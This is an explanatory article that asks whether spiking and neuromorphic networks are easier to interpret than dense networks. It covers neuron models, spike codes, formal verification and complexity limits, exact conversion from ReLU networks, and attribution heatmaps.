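# Are Spiking and Neuromorphic Networks Easier to Interpret than Dense Networks?

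## Spiking and dense networks, and what it means to interpret one

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose units signal to each other with spikes, which are brief all-or-none pulses like those that most neurons in a brain send. Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips or other physical devices that run such neuron-like units, usually on very little power. Almost all AI in everyday use, including the major language models, uses dense networks, whose layers pass real numbers to each other through large matrices of weights. Dense networks are hard to understand from the inside, even for the people who train them. Some researchers think spiking networks would be easier to understand, because their signals are discrete, most of their neurons are silent most of the time, and each neuron keeps an explicit internal state. Others expect them to be harder. The two groups disagree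 partly about how these networks behave and partly about what "understand" means.

### Dense units and spiking units

A unit in a dense network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Connecting a layer of 1,000 units to another layer of 1,000 takes a matrix of a million weights, and each unit in the second layer depends a little on every unit in the first. Training software sets the weights by calculating how the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), nudging all the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and repeating this many times.

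The wiring is not what separates the two kinds of network. In the spiking networks of *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025), every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, just as in a dense network. What differs is the traffic, which is a 1 or a 0 at each time step instead of a floating-point number, and the memory. A spiking neuron carries an internal state from one step to the next, where a plain dense unit starts afresh with every input. (Some dense networks do have memory. Tonic's *Short intro to spiking neural networks*, a page of software documentation, gives recurrent networks as the example. So internal state is not unique to spiking networks.)

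That internal state is the membrane potential, a voltage in a real neuron and a single number in a simulated one. The standard simple model of how it behaves, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that it acted roughly like a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, turn that circuit into a rule that a computer can apply step by step:

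$$v[t] = \beta \, v[t-1] + \text{input}[t]$$

Here $v$ is the membrane potential, the input is the weighted sum of whatever arrives at that step, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old potential survives the leak. When $v$ passes a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and its potential resets. With $\beta = 0.9$, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.3, the neuron fires at the fourth step:

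| Step | Left over after the leak | Input | Membrane potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.57 | no |
| 3 | 0.513 | 0.3 | 0.813 | no |
| 4 | 0.732 | 0.3 | 1.03 | yes |

Some models reset the potential to zero after a spike, and others subtract the threshold, which would leave 0.03 here. Either way, this neuron keeps firing every four steps. With an input of 0.1 or less, it would never fire, because the leak would cancel the input before the potential passed 1.

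At step 3 of this example, the potential is 0.813 and the neurons downstream receive nothing. At step 4 they receive a 1, and they would have received the same 1 if the potential had reached 1.4. A ReLU unit would have passed on the actual number. A recording of the spikes alone therefore leaves out most of the state, and a full recording needs the potentials too. Some designs also remove the leak by setting $\beta$ to 1, so an event from ten seconds ago counts exactly as much as one from a second ago. Eshraghian and colleagues list several low-power commercial chips that do this to save a multiplication.

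### Codes, training and chips

If every spike is identical, only the number and timing of spikes can carry information. If the same neuron resets to zero after each spike, it first fires at step 7 with an input of 0.2, at step 4 with 0.3, and at step 2 with 0.6. Over 100 steps, it fires 14, 25 and 50 times. An observer could recover the strength of the input by counting spikes (a rate code) or by noting when the first one came (a timing code). Eshraghian and colleagues also describe inputs that produce spikes only when something changes, which is how event-based cameras work.

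In this toy case the two readings agree, but in a trained network they may not, and an analyst who counts spikes could miss what the network is using. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) tested this on spoken digits that a simulated inner ear had turned into spikes. They removed spikes until each input neuron fired the same number of times in every recording, so that only timing could distinguish the digits. A dense network that saw only the counts scored 5%, which is chance. A spiking network scored 23%, and one that could also learn transmission delays scored 48%. Removing spikes at random also damaged some timing patterns, so these scores probably understate how much information timing can carry. Yu and colleagues then shifted each neuron's whole spike train by a random amount. This hurt accuracy more than shifting spikes individually by equally large amounts, even though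 it preserved the gaps between a neuron's own spikes. So most of the usable information was in the timing of neurons relative to each other, which is hard to see when inspecting neurons one at a time.

Training a spiking network runs into a problem that dense networks mostly avoid. Gradient descent needs to know how much a small change in the membrane potential changes the output. For a spike the answer is useless: moving the potential from 0.5 to 0.51 changes nothing, so the slope is zero, and right at the threshold the output jumps, so the slope is undefined. Surrogate gradients are the usual way around this, and Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, wrote an early tutorial on them. The network still runs on real spikes, but when the software computes the gradient it substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. Yu and colleagues use

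$$\frac{1}{(100\,|v - \text{threshold}| + 1)^2}$$

For the neuron in the table, this slope is about 0.003 at step 3 and 0.058 at step 4, so training gives the step with the spike roughly twenty times the weight of the step before it. The choice of curve is a convention, and other researchers use different ones. The running network has no such slope. This is harmless if the aim is a network that works, but more of a concern for anyone who later wants to use gradients to explain the network's decisions, because these gradients are not exact, while a dense network's are exact almost everywhere.

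Local learning rules don't use a network-wide error signal. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. In a common form, the strengthening is $A e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the time between the two spikes and $A$ and $\tau$ are constants, so it shrinks toward zero as the gap grows. Each weight change depends only on the spike times of the two neurons the weight connects, which makes the change easy to trace, but the network that thousands of these changes produce is not necessarily easy to understand. Engineers can also skip spiking training and use conversion, which turns a trained dense network into a spiking one that computes nearly or exactly the same function.

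Spiking networks can run on ordinary computers, and much of the research is done there. *Spiking Neural Networks for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Garcia-Palencia, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) explains that neuromorphic hardware saves energy by putting memory and processing in the same place and working only when a spike arrives. *It Is Simple to Program with Spiking Neurons* (2025), from Middlesex University, contrasts two very different neuromorphic machines. SpiNNaker simulates neurons on conventional processors, and the same network with the same input behaves identically on every run. BrainScaleS emulates neurons 10,000 times faster than real time, but they behave much less regularly.

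### Four senses of "interpretable"

People who argue about whether a network is interpretable often have different things in mind. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- *Readable state*: an observer can read every variable in the system at every moment.
- *Traceable causes*: given an output, an observer can work out which inputs and internal events produced it.
- *Correct prediction under intervention*: someone who silences a neuron or changes a weight can say beforehand what will happen, and turns out to be right.
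- *Short description*: there is an account of the algorithm that is much shorter than the full list of parts and weights and still gives the right answers.

The single neuron in the table meets every criterion. Its potential can be read directly. The inputs at steps 1 to 4 contributed 0.219, 0.243, 0.27 and 0.3 to the potential that crossed the threshold. The total exceeded the threshold by only 0.03, so all four were needed for it to spike at step 4. Removing the input at step 1 delays the spike to step 5, and removing the one at step 4 delays it to step 6. One line of algebra with a threshold and a reset describes the neuron completely.

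Larger systems can have some of these properties without the others. An example is a table with 1,024 rows, one for each combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, where a coin toss decides the answer in each row. Every entry is readable, any output traces back to a single row, and changing a row has an entirely predictable effect. But the table almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are $2^{1024}$ possible tables and fewer than $2^{1014}$ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

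An engineer could build that table as a spiking network with 1,024 hidden neurons, each of which fires for exactly one combination of inputs. Its signals would be discrete, its hidden layer would be sparse, with one neuron active at a time, and each hidden neuron would have a single clear meaning. The only way to describe its algorithm would still be to list the table's entries.

Trained networks are not coin tosses, but how closely they resemble this table is an open question. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that the resemblance is closer than people hope. They compare tic-tac-toe, which allows 255,168 different games but takes only three rules to play unbeatably, with Go, for which nobody has found a compact set of rules. However many rules a Go player writes down, the ones left out still matter. They think a network that recognizes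 objects is more like Go. Fewer than 100 lines of code define and train it, but the result has millions of weights, and researchers had trouble shrinking such networks below about 100,000 parameters. They think this is because most of the network's content comes from the world, which is complicated.

This argument rests on what people have failed to do so far, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks. Size alone does not rule one out, although the example here is an easy case because the network is linear. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose wiring confines its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe what all 5,000 neurons are doing at any moment.

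Spiking networks have the least to gain in readable state, because dense networks already have it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, replicate and alter everything inside a language model, yet it describes the field that studies these internals as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework. A spiking network simulated on an ordinary computer is no more readable than a dense one. If spiking helps interpretation, it has to help with causes, interventions or descriptions.

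One obstacle to a short description is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. Networks seem to produce such neurons because they have more things to represent than neurons to represent them with. Suppose a network with two neurons must represent dogs, bicycles and trumpets, which rarely appear together. It can use neuron A for dogs, neuron B for bicycles, and both at once for trumpets. This scheme, which interpretability researchers call superposition, works unless a dog and a bicycle appear in the same picture. But a researcher who watches only neuron A will see it respond to both dogs and trumpets, and will struggle to label it.

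The example does not depend on real-valued signals. Both neurons are either on or off, so switching to spikes does not by itself get rid of polysemantic neurons. Timing codes could make the problem worse, because a neuron might stand for one thing when it fires early and another when it fires late.

### The claims for and against spiking networks

The argument from logic is that a spike either happens or does not, so a researcher can write a neuron's firing as a true-or-false formula over the spikes that reach it, and give the formula to automated reasoning software that explains individual decisions. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) makes this argument, which is mainly about traceable causes, for neurons without a leak and with weights of only two or three possible values. The paper attributes the advantage to the network's Boolean nature,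 which binary networks without spikes share, so the argument is for binary values rather than for spiking in particular.

A related claim is that spiking networks behave like finite state machines, systems that are always in one of a finite list of states and move between them by fixed rules. De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa (2018), in *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning*, model each neuron as such a machine with a clock. Verification software can then check whether a change to the wiring alters what the network does, which would guarantee a correct prediction under intervention. But the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons, each with ten distinguishable levels of potential, have ten billion joint states. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking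 Neural Networks*, say that for networks with random firing this growth makes verification "intractable beyond a handful of neurons" unless someone simplifies the model first.

Sparse activity could also make a network easier to interpret, because if only a few neurons fire for a given input, there are fewer events to trace and each neuron may have a narrower function. Spiking networks can be sparse. In an image classifier that Maria Papadopouli's group at the University of Crete analyzed in *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), the average neuron fired about 0.07 times per image. The group does not say that this makes the network easier to interpret, and outright supporters of the claim are hard to find. The clearest is an anonymous commenter under *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*, a forum post about non-spiking language models. The commenter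 wants enormously wide networks in which only a small portion is active at once, arguing that parts that do fewer things are easier to label. Another commenter there is confident that networks with coarser values would need many more neurons and would be no easier to interpret.

Proponents of brain-like structure argue that it is modular, so an observer can match the modules to brain regions and study them separately. Nikola Kasabov's group makes a similar argument for NeuCube, a spiking system for brain recordings that arranges its neurons in three dimensions according to a brain atlas. Garcia-Palencia, Kasabov and colleagues write that brain-inspired spiking networks hold significant promise for interpretability and for transparent analysis of brain data. But the group does not think spiking alone makes a network interpretable. *Deep Learning of Explainable EEG Patterns as Dynamic Spatiotemporal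 Clusters and Rules* (Doborjeh, Doborjeh and colleagues, 2021), which Kasabov also co-authored, concedes that spiking networks "remain as black boxes" and credits NeuCube with making them interpretable. NeuCube groups neurons around the electrode that sends them the most spikes, then extracts if-then rules from the groups' activity.

By contrast, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that brain-like networks would be very hard to interpret because their neurons fire asynchronously, and that synchronous matrix operations are the most readable of the known routes to general intelligence. Its second argument may matter more. The essay attributes the difficulty mainly to what a network has learned, and predicts that any system able to predict text as well as GPT-4 would be about as hard to understand, whatever its parts. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's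 view of Go. If it is right, the causes of a spiking language model's behavior might be easier or harder to trace than those of a dense model's, but a description of the spiking model would be no shorter.

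## Spiking networks as state machines and as translations of dense networks

A subway turnstile is a finite state machine with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again, which is almost a complete description. If spiking networks were machines like this in a useful sense, they would have a real advantage over dense networks, mainly because their descriptions would be short. But engineers can also translate a dense network into a spiking one neuron by neuron. If the translation preserves what every neuron responds to, it should also preserve whatever made the original hard to understand.

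### Automata that people build from spiking neurons

Researchers at Middlesex University build finite state machines out of spiking neurons. The basic component in *It Is Simple to Program with Spiking Neurons* is a cell assembly, a group of ten leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Eight of them excite the rest of the group, and the other two inhibit those eight. Once the eight fire together, they keep making each other fire every 5 milliseconds, indefinitely. If extra input speeds them up, the two inhibitory neurons start firing and slow them down. So the group is either on or off, and stays that way until something switches it.

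The programmer then assigns one assembly to each state and one to each possible input. A turnstile needs "locked", "unlocked", "coin" and "push". The connections are too weak for "locked" or "coin" to start "unlocked" alone, but the two together can. "Unlocked" then inhibits both of them, which completes the change of state. A push on a locked turnstile should leave it locked, but if "locked" inhibited its predecessor as "unlocked" does, it would switch itself off. The Middlesex researchers therefore add an assembly that comes on briefly and then restarts "locked".

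With these parts they built an agent that moves around four virtual rooms, obeys typed commands and answers questions about where an apple and a banana are. Its language parser has 34 states and 21 words, which makes 55 assemblies and 550 neurons. A reader who has the list of assemblies can easily follow a recording of the agent's spikes. For example, neurons 1834 to 1843 represent the resting state of the automaton that manages the agent's map of the rooms. They fire steadily from 984 to 2,334 milliseconds and stop when the agent has to look up the answer to "Where is the apple?" in the map.

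This agent is interpretable in all four senses, but mostly because of the list, which existed before the neurons did. Someone who received the same two thousand or so neurons in shuffled order, without the list, would first have to find the assemblies, which the strong connections inside each one would make feasible. They would then have to work out that one of the assemblies means "apple".

The part of the agent that learns also gave its designers the most trouble. The map binds an object to a room through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and in the original version nothing could undo a binding. In the new version, undoing one takes about 13 seconds of simulated time and a timer with more than 2,500 neurons, which is more than the whole original agent has.

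Designed networks can also hold continuous quantities. The Middlesex researchers mention balanced networks, which can represent changing variables and are useful for controlling robots. In one family of these, spike coding networks, every neuron has a geometric meaning. Suppose such a network uses four neurons to track a point that moves slowly on a plane, and their spikes shift its estimate of the point's position by 0.1 to the east, west, north and south respectively. Each neuron is designed to fire only when its spike would bring the estimate closer to the point. A shift of 0.1 to the east helps only if the estimate is more than 0.05 too far west, so the east neuron's threshold is set at 0.05. Its membrane potential measures how far west of the point the estimate is.

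The geometry also lets us correctly predict the effect of an intervention, including its size. If we add four more neurons for the diagonals and then silence the east neuron, the estimate still follows the point eastward because the northeast and southeast neurons make up for the loss, but the largest eastward lag grows from 0.05 to about 0.07. *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) takes a similarly quantitative approach to circuits that select one signal among many, and derives bounds on how many neurons they need and how long they take.

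In all these systems the meaning of each neuron comes from the design. Gradient descent supplies no such list.

### How many states an ordinary network has

The Middlesex agent is a state machine by design, but any spiking network with finite-precision potentials is formally one too. Each potential can take only finitely many values, and the next set of potentials depends only on the present set and the input. But the number of joint states again grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons with eight voltage levels each have $8^{10}$ joint states, about a billion, and a hundred have about $2 \times 10^{90}$. If spikes take time to arrive, the state also includes the spikes in transit. Delays of up to five steps add up to five bits per neuron, which raises the ten-neuron total to about $10^{24}$.

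A state diagram explains a turnstile because it has only two states and four transitions, but a correct diagram with a billion states would be too large to explain anything. So the formal result gives a network a readable state and exact rules for moving between states, which a simulated network already had, but it doesn't make its description any shorter.

The state-machine description doesn't favor spiking networks over dense ones either. A recurrent dense network that stores its activations as 32-bit numbers is also a finite state machine. A plain dense network, which carries nothing over from one input to the next, is a machine with a single state. By this measure, the spiking neuron's memory makes a network harder to interpret because it adds states.

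A supporter of the state-machine view can fairly reply that most joint states never occur. Zandian Jazi and colleagues counted the states that small networks can actually reach. For chains of neurons, each driving the next, they found:

| Neurons in the chain | No randomness | Random firing | Random firing and refractory period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 23 | 246 |
| 3 | 23 | 275 | 13,180 |
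| 4 | 42 | 6,917 | 362,289 |

(The refractory period is a pause after each spike during which the neuron fires less readily or not at all.) In the example of a chain with random firing, each neuron has 242 combinations of potential and spike, so four neurons could have more than three billion, but only 6,917 occur. Without randomness the count rises slowly, and all 42 states could be drawn on a sheet of paper. But a chain is about the simplest kind of network, and with random firing each added neuron multiplies the count by a larger factor (3.8, then 12, then 25).

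A trained network has too many states to draw as a state machine. Izhikevich (2025), in *Spiking Manifesto*, trained a spiking recurrent network with 5 million parameters to predict the next character of English text. The network uses 64 look-up tables instead of simulating neurons one by one. Each table compares the spike times of ten pairs of neurons, and the ten yes-or-no results select one of its 1,024 rows. The sum of the selected rows helps set the next spike times. If the state of the network is the set of selected rows, there are $2^{640}$ states, or about $10^{192}$, and Izhikevich concludes that the comparison with finite state machines "might not be useful". This is an overcount, because the order in which the neurons fire settles every comparison, and 64 neurons can fire in only about $10^{89}$ different orders (ignoring ties), but that is still too many states to draw.

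An observer can trace the causes of a single update in the network by listing the 64 rows that contributed to it and ignoring the other 65,000 or so. But Izhikevich's software picked the pairs of neurons at random before training began, so no row has a built-in meaning.

### What verification software can settle

The state-machine view is promising mainly because software can search state spaces too large for a person to read. If a program checks every reachable state, its answer holds for all of them, which testing on examples can't guarantee.

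De Maria and colleagues used this approach to show that nothing that happened before a single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron's last spike can affect what the neuron does next. This makes causes easier to trace, because the search through a neuron's own past can stop at its last spike. The result depends on the potential resetting to zero. If the neuron subtracts the threshold instead, the remainder carries over, so earlier events can still matter. They also proved which firing patterns in a standard catalog of real neurons' behavior their model can and can't reproduce. They then searched for weights that would make a network behave in a given way, and tested this on groups of neurons that inhibit each other. De Maria's group later verified other microcircuits of this kind.

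Timed-automata verification has worked on single neurons and microcircuits. For the probabilistic models in the table, Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate how large a network can be verified with 2 gigabytes of memory for the checker's data structure. With random firing and a refractory period, the largest chain they expect to verify has four neurons, and checking a diamond-shaped network of five ran out of memory. Without randomness, the limit is somewhere above ten neurons, while even a small image classifier has hundreds.

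Simplifying the model makes it easier to verify. When Zandian Jazi and colleagues round all weights to whole numbers from −3 to 3, a chain of four neurons has only 88 reachable states, and they expect to verify chains of about eight neurons with all the other details included. But the rounded network doesn't always behave like the original. On a scale where the largest weight is 100, an input of weight 80 should trigger a neuron with a threshold of 80. After rounding, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron stays silent. Two inputs of weight 50 should not trigger a neuron with a threshold of 120, but after rounding they do. A proof about the rounded network therefore may not hold for the original, although the researchers derive how far from the threshold such errors can occur.

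Another option is to verify small groups of neurons separately and combine the results. Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, give each group a contract that guarantees certain outputs if its inputs meet certain conditions. They call their progress preliminary and hope to reach medium-sized models. The approach seems promising for networks assembled from known parts, but in a trained network someone would first have to find groups of neurons worth writing contracts for.

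Better software will ease these limits, but complexity theory suggests that no tool will remove them. Wolfgang Maass proved in 1996 that spiking networks can compute anything a Turing machine can. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) summarizes the construction, in which a single fixed network, given suitable weights, can imitate any Turing machine with a certain number of tapes and encodes its output in the exact timing of its spikes. Therefore, no procedure can decide, for every spiking network, whether a particular neuron will ever fire, because that would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

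Maass's proof needs spike times of unlimited precision. With finite precision, a program can in principle run the network until a state repeats, but this can take a very long time. For example, 40 neurons without a leak can be connected in a chain so that each fires once for every two spikes it receives. If the first neuron receives a spike at every step, the last neuron will first fire after about a trillion steps. Anyone who understands the chain can calculate this number ($2^{40}$) without running the network, so a short description can replace a very long simulation. This raises the question of whether a similar shortcut exists for every network.

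Sharma and Srivastava's own result makes that very unlikely. They consider simple networks in which each neuron adds up the weighted spikes from the previous step, fires if the sum reaches a threshold, and keeps no memory of its own. Determining whether the output neuron will ever fire after the input neuron fires once is PSPACE-complete, even if no neuron has more than six connections. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Sharma and Srivastava also prove that it is at least as hard to find the smallest set of neurons that can produce the output alone, or the individual neurons without which the output never occurs. Researchers ask these questions when they do ablations, silencing parts of a network to see what changes.

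These neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with a total leak ($\beta = 0$), so the result covers any method meant to work on all leaky integrate-and-fire networks. But Sharma and Srivastava trace the difficulty to recurrence, where a neuron's state can depend on its own earlier state, so spikes are not what makes the problem hard. Recurrent dense networks have that property too, unlike plain dense networks. The result also concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier.

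It is still not hard to find out what a network does with one particular input. Kwisthout and Donselaar (2020), in *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks*, consider networks that an ordinary computer can build in polynomial time and that then run for polynomial time. They prove that such networks solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. A computer can simulate one of these networks by going through the neurons at each step, working out which ones fire, and passing the spikes along, so a complete record of a single run takes relatively little computation. Checking claims about every possible input or the network's whole future takes much more.

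### Translating a dense network into spikes

The argument from translation starts with converting dense networks into spiking ones, most simply with a rate code. Suppose a ReLU unit in a dense network has an activation of 0.37 for some image. We replace it with an integrate-and-fire neuron that has no leak and a threshold of 1, and give the neuron an input of 0.37 at each of 100 steps. Each time the neuron fires, its potential drops by the threshold instead of resetting to zero.

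The potential goes from 0.37 to 0.74 to 1.11, at which point the neuron fires and keeps the remaining 0.11. It then climbs to 0.48, 0.85 and 1.22, and the neuron fires again and keeps 0.22. Over 100 steps the neuron receives 37 in total, and every spike removes exactly 1, so it fires 37 times. Dividing the spike count by 100 gives back the 0.37. If the potential reset to zero after each spike, the neuron would lose the remainder and fire only 33 times. A neuron with a negative total input never fires, which matches the ReLU's output of zero.

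The spike count matches the activation more precisely when there are more steps. Over 100 steps, activations of 0.37 and 0.374 both give 37 spikes, and over ten steps 0.37 gives only three. The neuron can fire only once per step, so it can't represent activations above 1, and engineers rescale the network first.

The order in which spikes arrive causes a worse problem in deeper layers. Say a neuron receives 37 spikes with a weight of 0.5 and 60 spikes with a weight of −0.2. The total is 6.5, so it should fire six times. But if all the positive spikes arrive first, it fires 18 times, and the negative spikes that arrive later can't cancel that output.

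Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2022), in *An Exact Mapping From ReLU Networks to Spiking Neural Networks*, get rid of both problems with a timing code. Each neuron fires once, and the stronger its activation, the earlier it fires. *S4NN* (2019) had already treated a ReLU's output as roughly equivalent to an early spike. Stanojevic and colleagues made the correspondence exact:

$$\text{activation} = t_{\max} - t_{\text{spike}}$$

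Here $t_{\max}$ is the end of the time window in which that layer may fire. Each layer's window opens only after the previous layer's window closes, so no neuron fires before all its inputs have arrived. A neuron with zero activation fires at the end of its window or, in a variant that saves energy, not at all.

A small case shows the mechanism. A ReLU unit has inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 0.6 and −0.4 and no bias, so its output is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.22$. In the spiking version the input layer's window runs from time 0 to 1, and the inputs become spikes at 0.5 and 0.8. Each spike switches on a constant current, with the weight as its strength. The neuron also receives a steady current of 0.8, which the conversion chooses so that the potential will rise at a rate of exactly 1 once all the inputs have arrived. From time 1 onward the potential is

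$$0.8t + 0.6(t - 0.5) - 0.4(t - 0.8) = t + 0.02$$

The neuron's own window runs from time 1 to time 2. The conversion sets the threshold at 1.8 so that a neuron whose inputs are both zero reaches it at exactly time 2. This neuron reaches it at time 1.78, which is 0.22 before the end of the window, and 0.22 is also the ReLU's output.

Stanojevic and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers with up to 16 layers, most of them pretrained networks from online repositories. The spiking and dense versions chose the same class for every image. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, both scored 93.59%. The equivalence is mathematically exact, but small errors in hardware can break it. Random timing errors of 0.01 lowered the score only to 92.93%, but accuracy collapsed when each neuron's steady current had a random error of about 0.1%.

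Each ReLU unit has its own spiking counterpart, and anyone can recover the unit's activation from the spike time. The conversion rescales the units, but this is easy to reverse. So if a dense neuron has high activations for dogs and trumpets, its counterpart fires early for both and is exactly as polysemantic. All the features of the original network carry over. Any short description of what the dense network does also becomes a description of the spiking network once the conversion recipe is added, and that recipe is the same few lines for a small network and a huge one.

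The translation also works in reverse. *High-performance deep spiking neural networks with 0.3 spikes per neuron* (2023) proves that a network of this one-spike type has an equivalent ReLU network, so an analyst can translate it into a dense network and use all the tools that exist for those. The shortest description of a spiking network in this family is about as long as that of its dense equivalent.

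Spiking alone does not make a network transparent, because every opaque ReLU network of the kind Stanojevic and colleagues convert has an equivalent spiking network that is just as opaque. This does not show whether spiking networks produced in other ways are typically clearer.

### How many patterns spike times allow

Converted networks use very little of what spike trains can express. The neuron that represents 0.37 fires 37 times in 100 steps, and there are about $3.4 \times 10^{27}$ ways to arrange those spikes. A rate code treats every arrangement as the same value, while a network that uses timing can give them different meanings.

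The number of possible spike patterns grows rapidly with the number of neurons. Three neurons that each fire once can do so in six different orders. Izhikevich points out that 60 neurons have 60! orders, more than the number of particles in the visible universe, even though the spike counts are always the same. If exact times also matter, 100 neurons that each fire once within 100 milliseconds have $100^{100}$ patterns at a resolution of 1 millisecond.

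Izhikevich contrasts this with a much smaller capacity for dense networks, but he counts every distinguishable spike pattern and, for dense networks, only vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Counted the same way as the spikes, 100 dense units with 32-bit activations have about $10^{963}$ patterns. The exact mapping supports the same conclusion, since one spike time there carries the same information as one activation. So timing codes allow far more patterns than spike counts do, but they don't give spiking networks more capacity than dense ones.

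The extra patterns mostly make the network harder for an observer to interpret. Most differences between spike trains may have no effect on the rest of the network, and the observer has to find out which ones do. Izhikevich's look-up tables make this easier because they come with an explicit list of comparisons, which an ordinary leaky integrate-and-fire network lacks. If a table is listed as comparing neurons 1 and 2, it uses the order in which they fire, not their exact spike times.

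A timing code can also encode meaning in the order in which two neurons fire. In a hypothetical example from Izhikevich, neuron 1 firing after neuron 2 marks masculine nouns such as "king" and "boy", and the reverse order marks "queen" and "girl". Each of these neurons can also take part in other comparisons with other partners. In such a code, meanings belong to pairs of neurons, so neuron 1 has no clear meaning by itself.

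### Whether training with spikes leads to simpler solutions

The best reply to the translation argument is that a spiking network doesn't have to be converted from a dense one. A network trained with spikes from the start might settle on a simpler solution than a dense network would. This is plausible because a leak makes a network lose old information, a penalty on spikes discourages unnecessary activity, and hardware noise degrades solutions that depend on fine distinctions. Any of these could push training toward simpler algorithms.

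There is some evidence from the one-spike family, but it is not encouraging. *It's time to spike* describes how the network with 0.3 spikes per neuron was trained. Earlier networks of this type were less accurate than dense ones, which the paper attributes to gradients that vanished or exploded during training. Careful starting weights helped at first, but the weights later drifted back into the unstable range. The researchers solved the problem by reformulating the neuron so that the spiking network follows the same path through training as a ReLU network. The measured alignment between the two paths stayed at 1, which is perfect alignment, throughout training. The resulting networks matched the accuracy of dense ones on several image benchmarks.

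A network can train directly with spikes, fire less than once for every three neurons per image, and still arrive at the solution that a dense network would have found. However, the researchers designed it to do this. Their earlier version left the ReLU path, and other kinds of spiking network presumably do too. The different solutions they reach are not necessarily simpler.

The architecture doesn't force the algorithm to be simple, either. Biccari (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks*, proves that networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs as closely as desired, including functions with no short description. The proof relies partly on a final layer that doesn't spike. Biccari also shows that, under fairly natural conditions, the number of spikes stays the same or falls from one layer to the next. This could make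 causes easier to trace in deep networks by leaving fewer events to follow, but it has no direct bearing on how simple the algorithm is.

Comparing trained networks can confuse the effects of the architecture with those of the training method. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) notes that when a trained spiking network performs poorly, either could be at fault, and nobody can tell which without knowing the best result that the architecture allows. The paper reformulates training as a convex problem, in which every local optimum is global, to calculate that best result. Similarly, if a spiking network learned a simpler algorithm than a dense one, the cause might be the spikes, or it might be that surrogate gradients are too crude to find a complicated algorithm. A fair test would compare networks that reach the same accuracy on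 the same task, and would vary both the training method and the type of neuron.

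## Explaining single decisions of trained spiking networks

Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to a particular output, for example which pixels led a network to label a photo as a dog. For the single neuron that fired at step 4 in the opening example, this took a few multiplications. In a trained network, the contributions pass through several layers of thresholds, and researchers disagree about how to calculate each input's share. The scores are meant to trace an output to its causes. This can be tested by removing inputs, since removing those with the highest scores should change the output more than removing others.

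### Heatmaps from spikes alone

Grad-CAM is a popular attribution method for dense image classifiers. It draws a heatmap over the image by weighting the activity in one layer by the gradient of the score for a chosen class. On a spiking network, it has to use surrogate gradients, which are approximate. Kim and Panda (2021) tried this in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals* and got smooth heatmaps with little contrast between regions. They attribute this to errors that build up as the surrogate gradient is passed back through the layers.

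Their alternative, the Spike Activation Map, needs no gradients. It relies on an observation from neuroscience, that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. If a neuron fires at time $t$, each of its earlier spikes, at time $t'$, adds

$$e^{-\gamma |t - t'|}$$

to its score, where $\gamma$ sets how fast old spikes lose importance. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a neuron that fires now and also fired one and two steps ago scores 0.61 + 0.37 = 0.98. If its earlier spikes came five and eight steps ago, it scores only 0.10. A neuron that is silent now scores zero. Adding up the scores of all the neurons in a layer that look at the same spot gives one heatmap per time step.

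Kim and Panda used heatmaps to explain the decisions of an 11-layer spiking network that sorts small photos into 200 classes. The heatmaps looked sensible. For a picture of a lion, a shallow layer's heatmap highlighted the eyes and nose, and a deeper layer's highlighted the whole face. They then measured how closely the heatmaps matched Grad-CAM heatmaps from a dense network. Spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients matched better than converted ones, and Kim and Panda concluded that the surrogate-trained networks are more interpretable. But this score measures agreement with a different network, and a spiking network need not rely on the same parts of an image. They did not check whether removing the highlighted regions changed the prediction.

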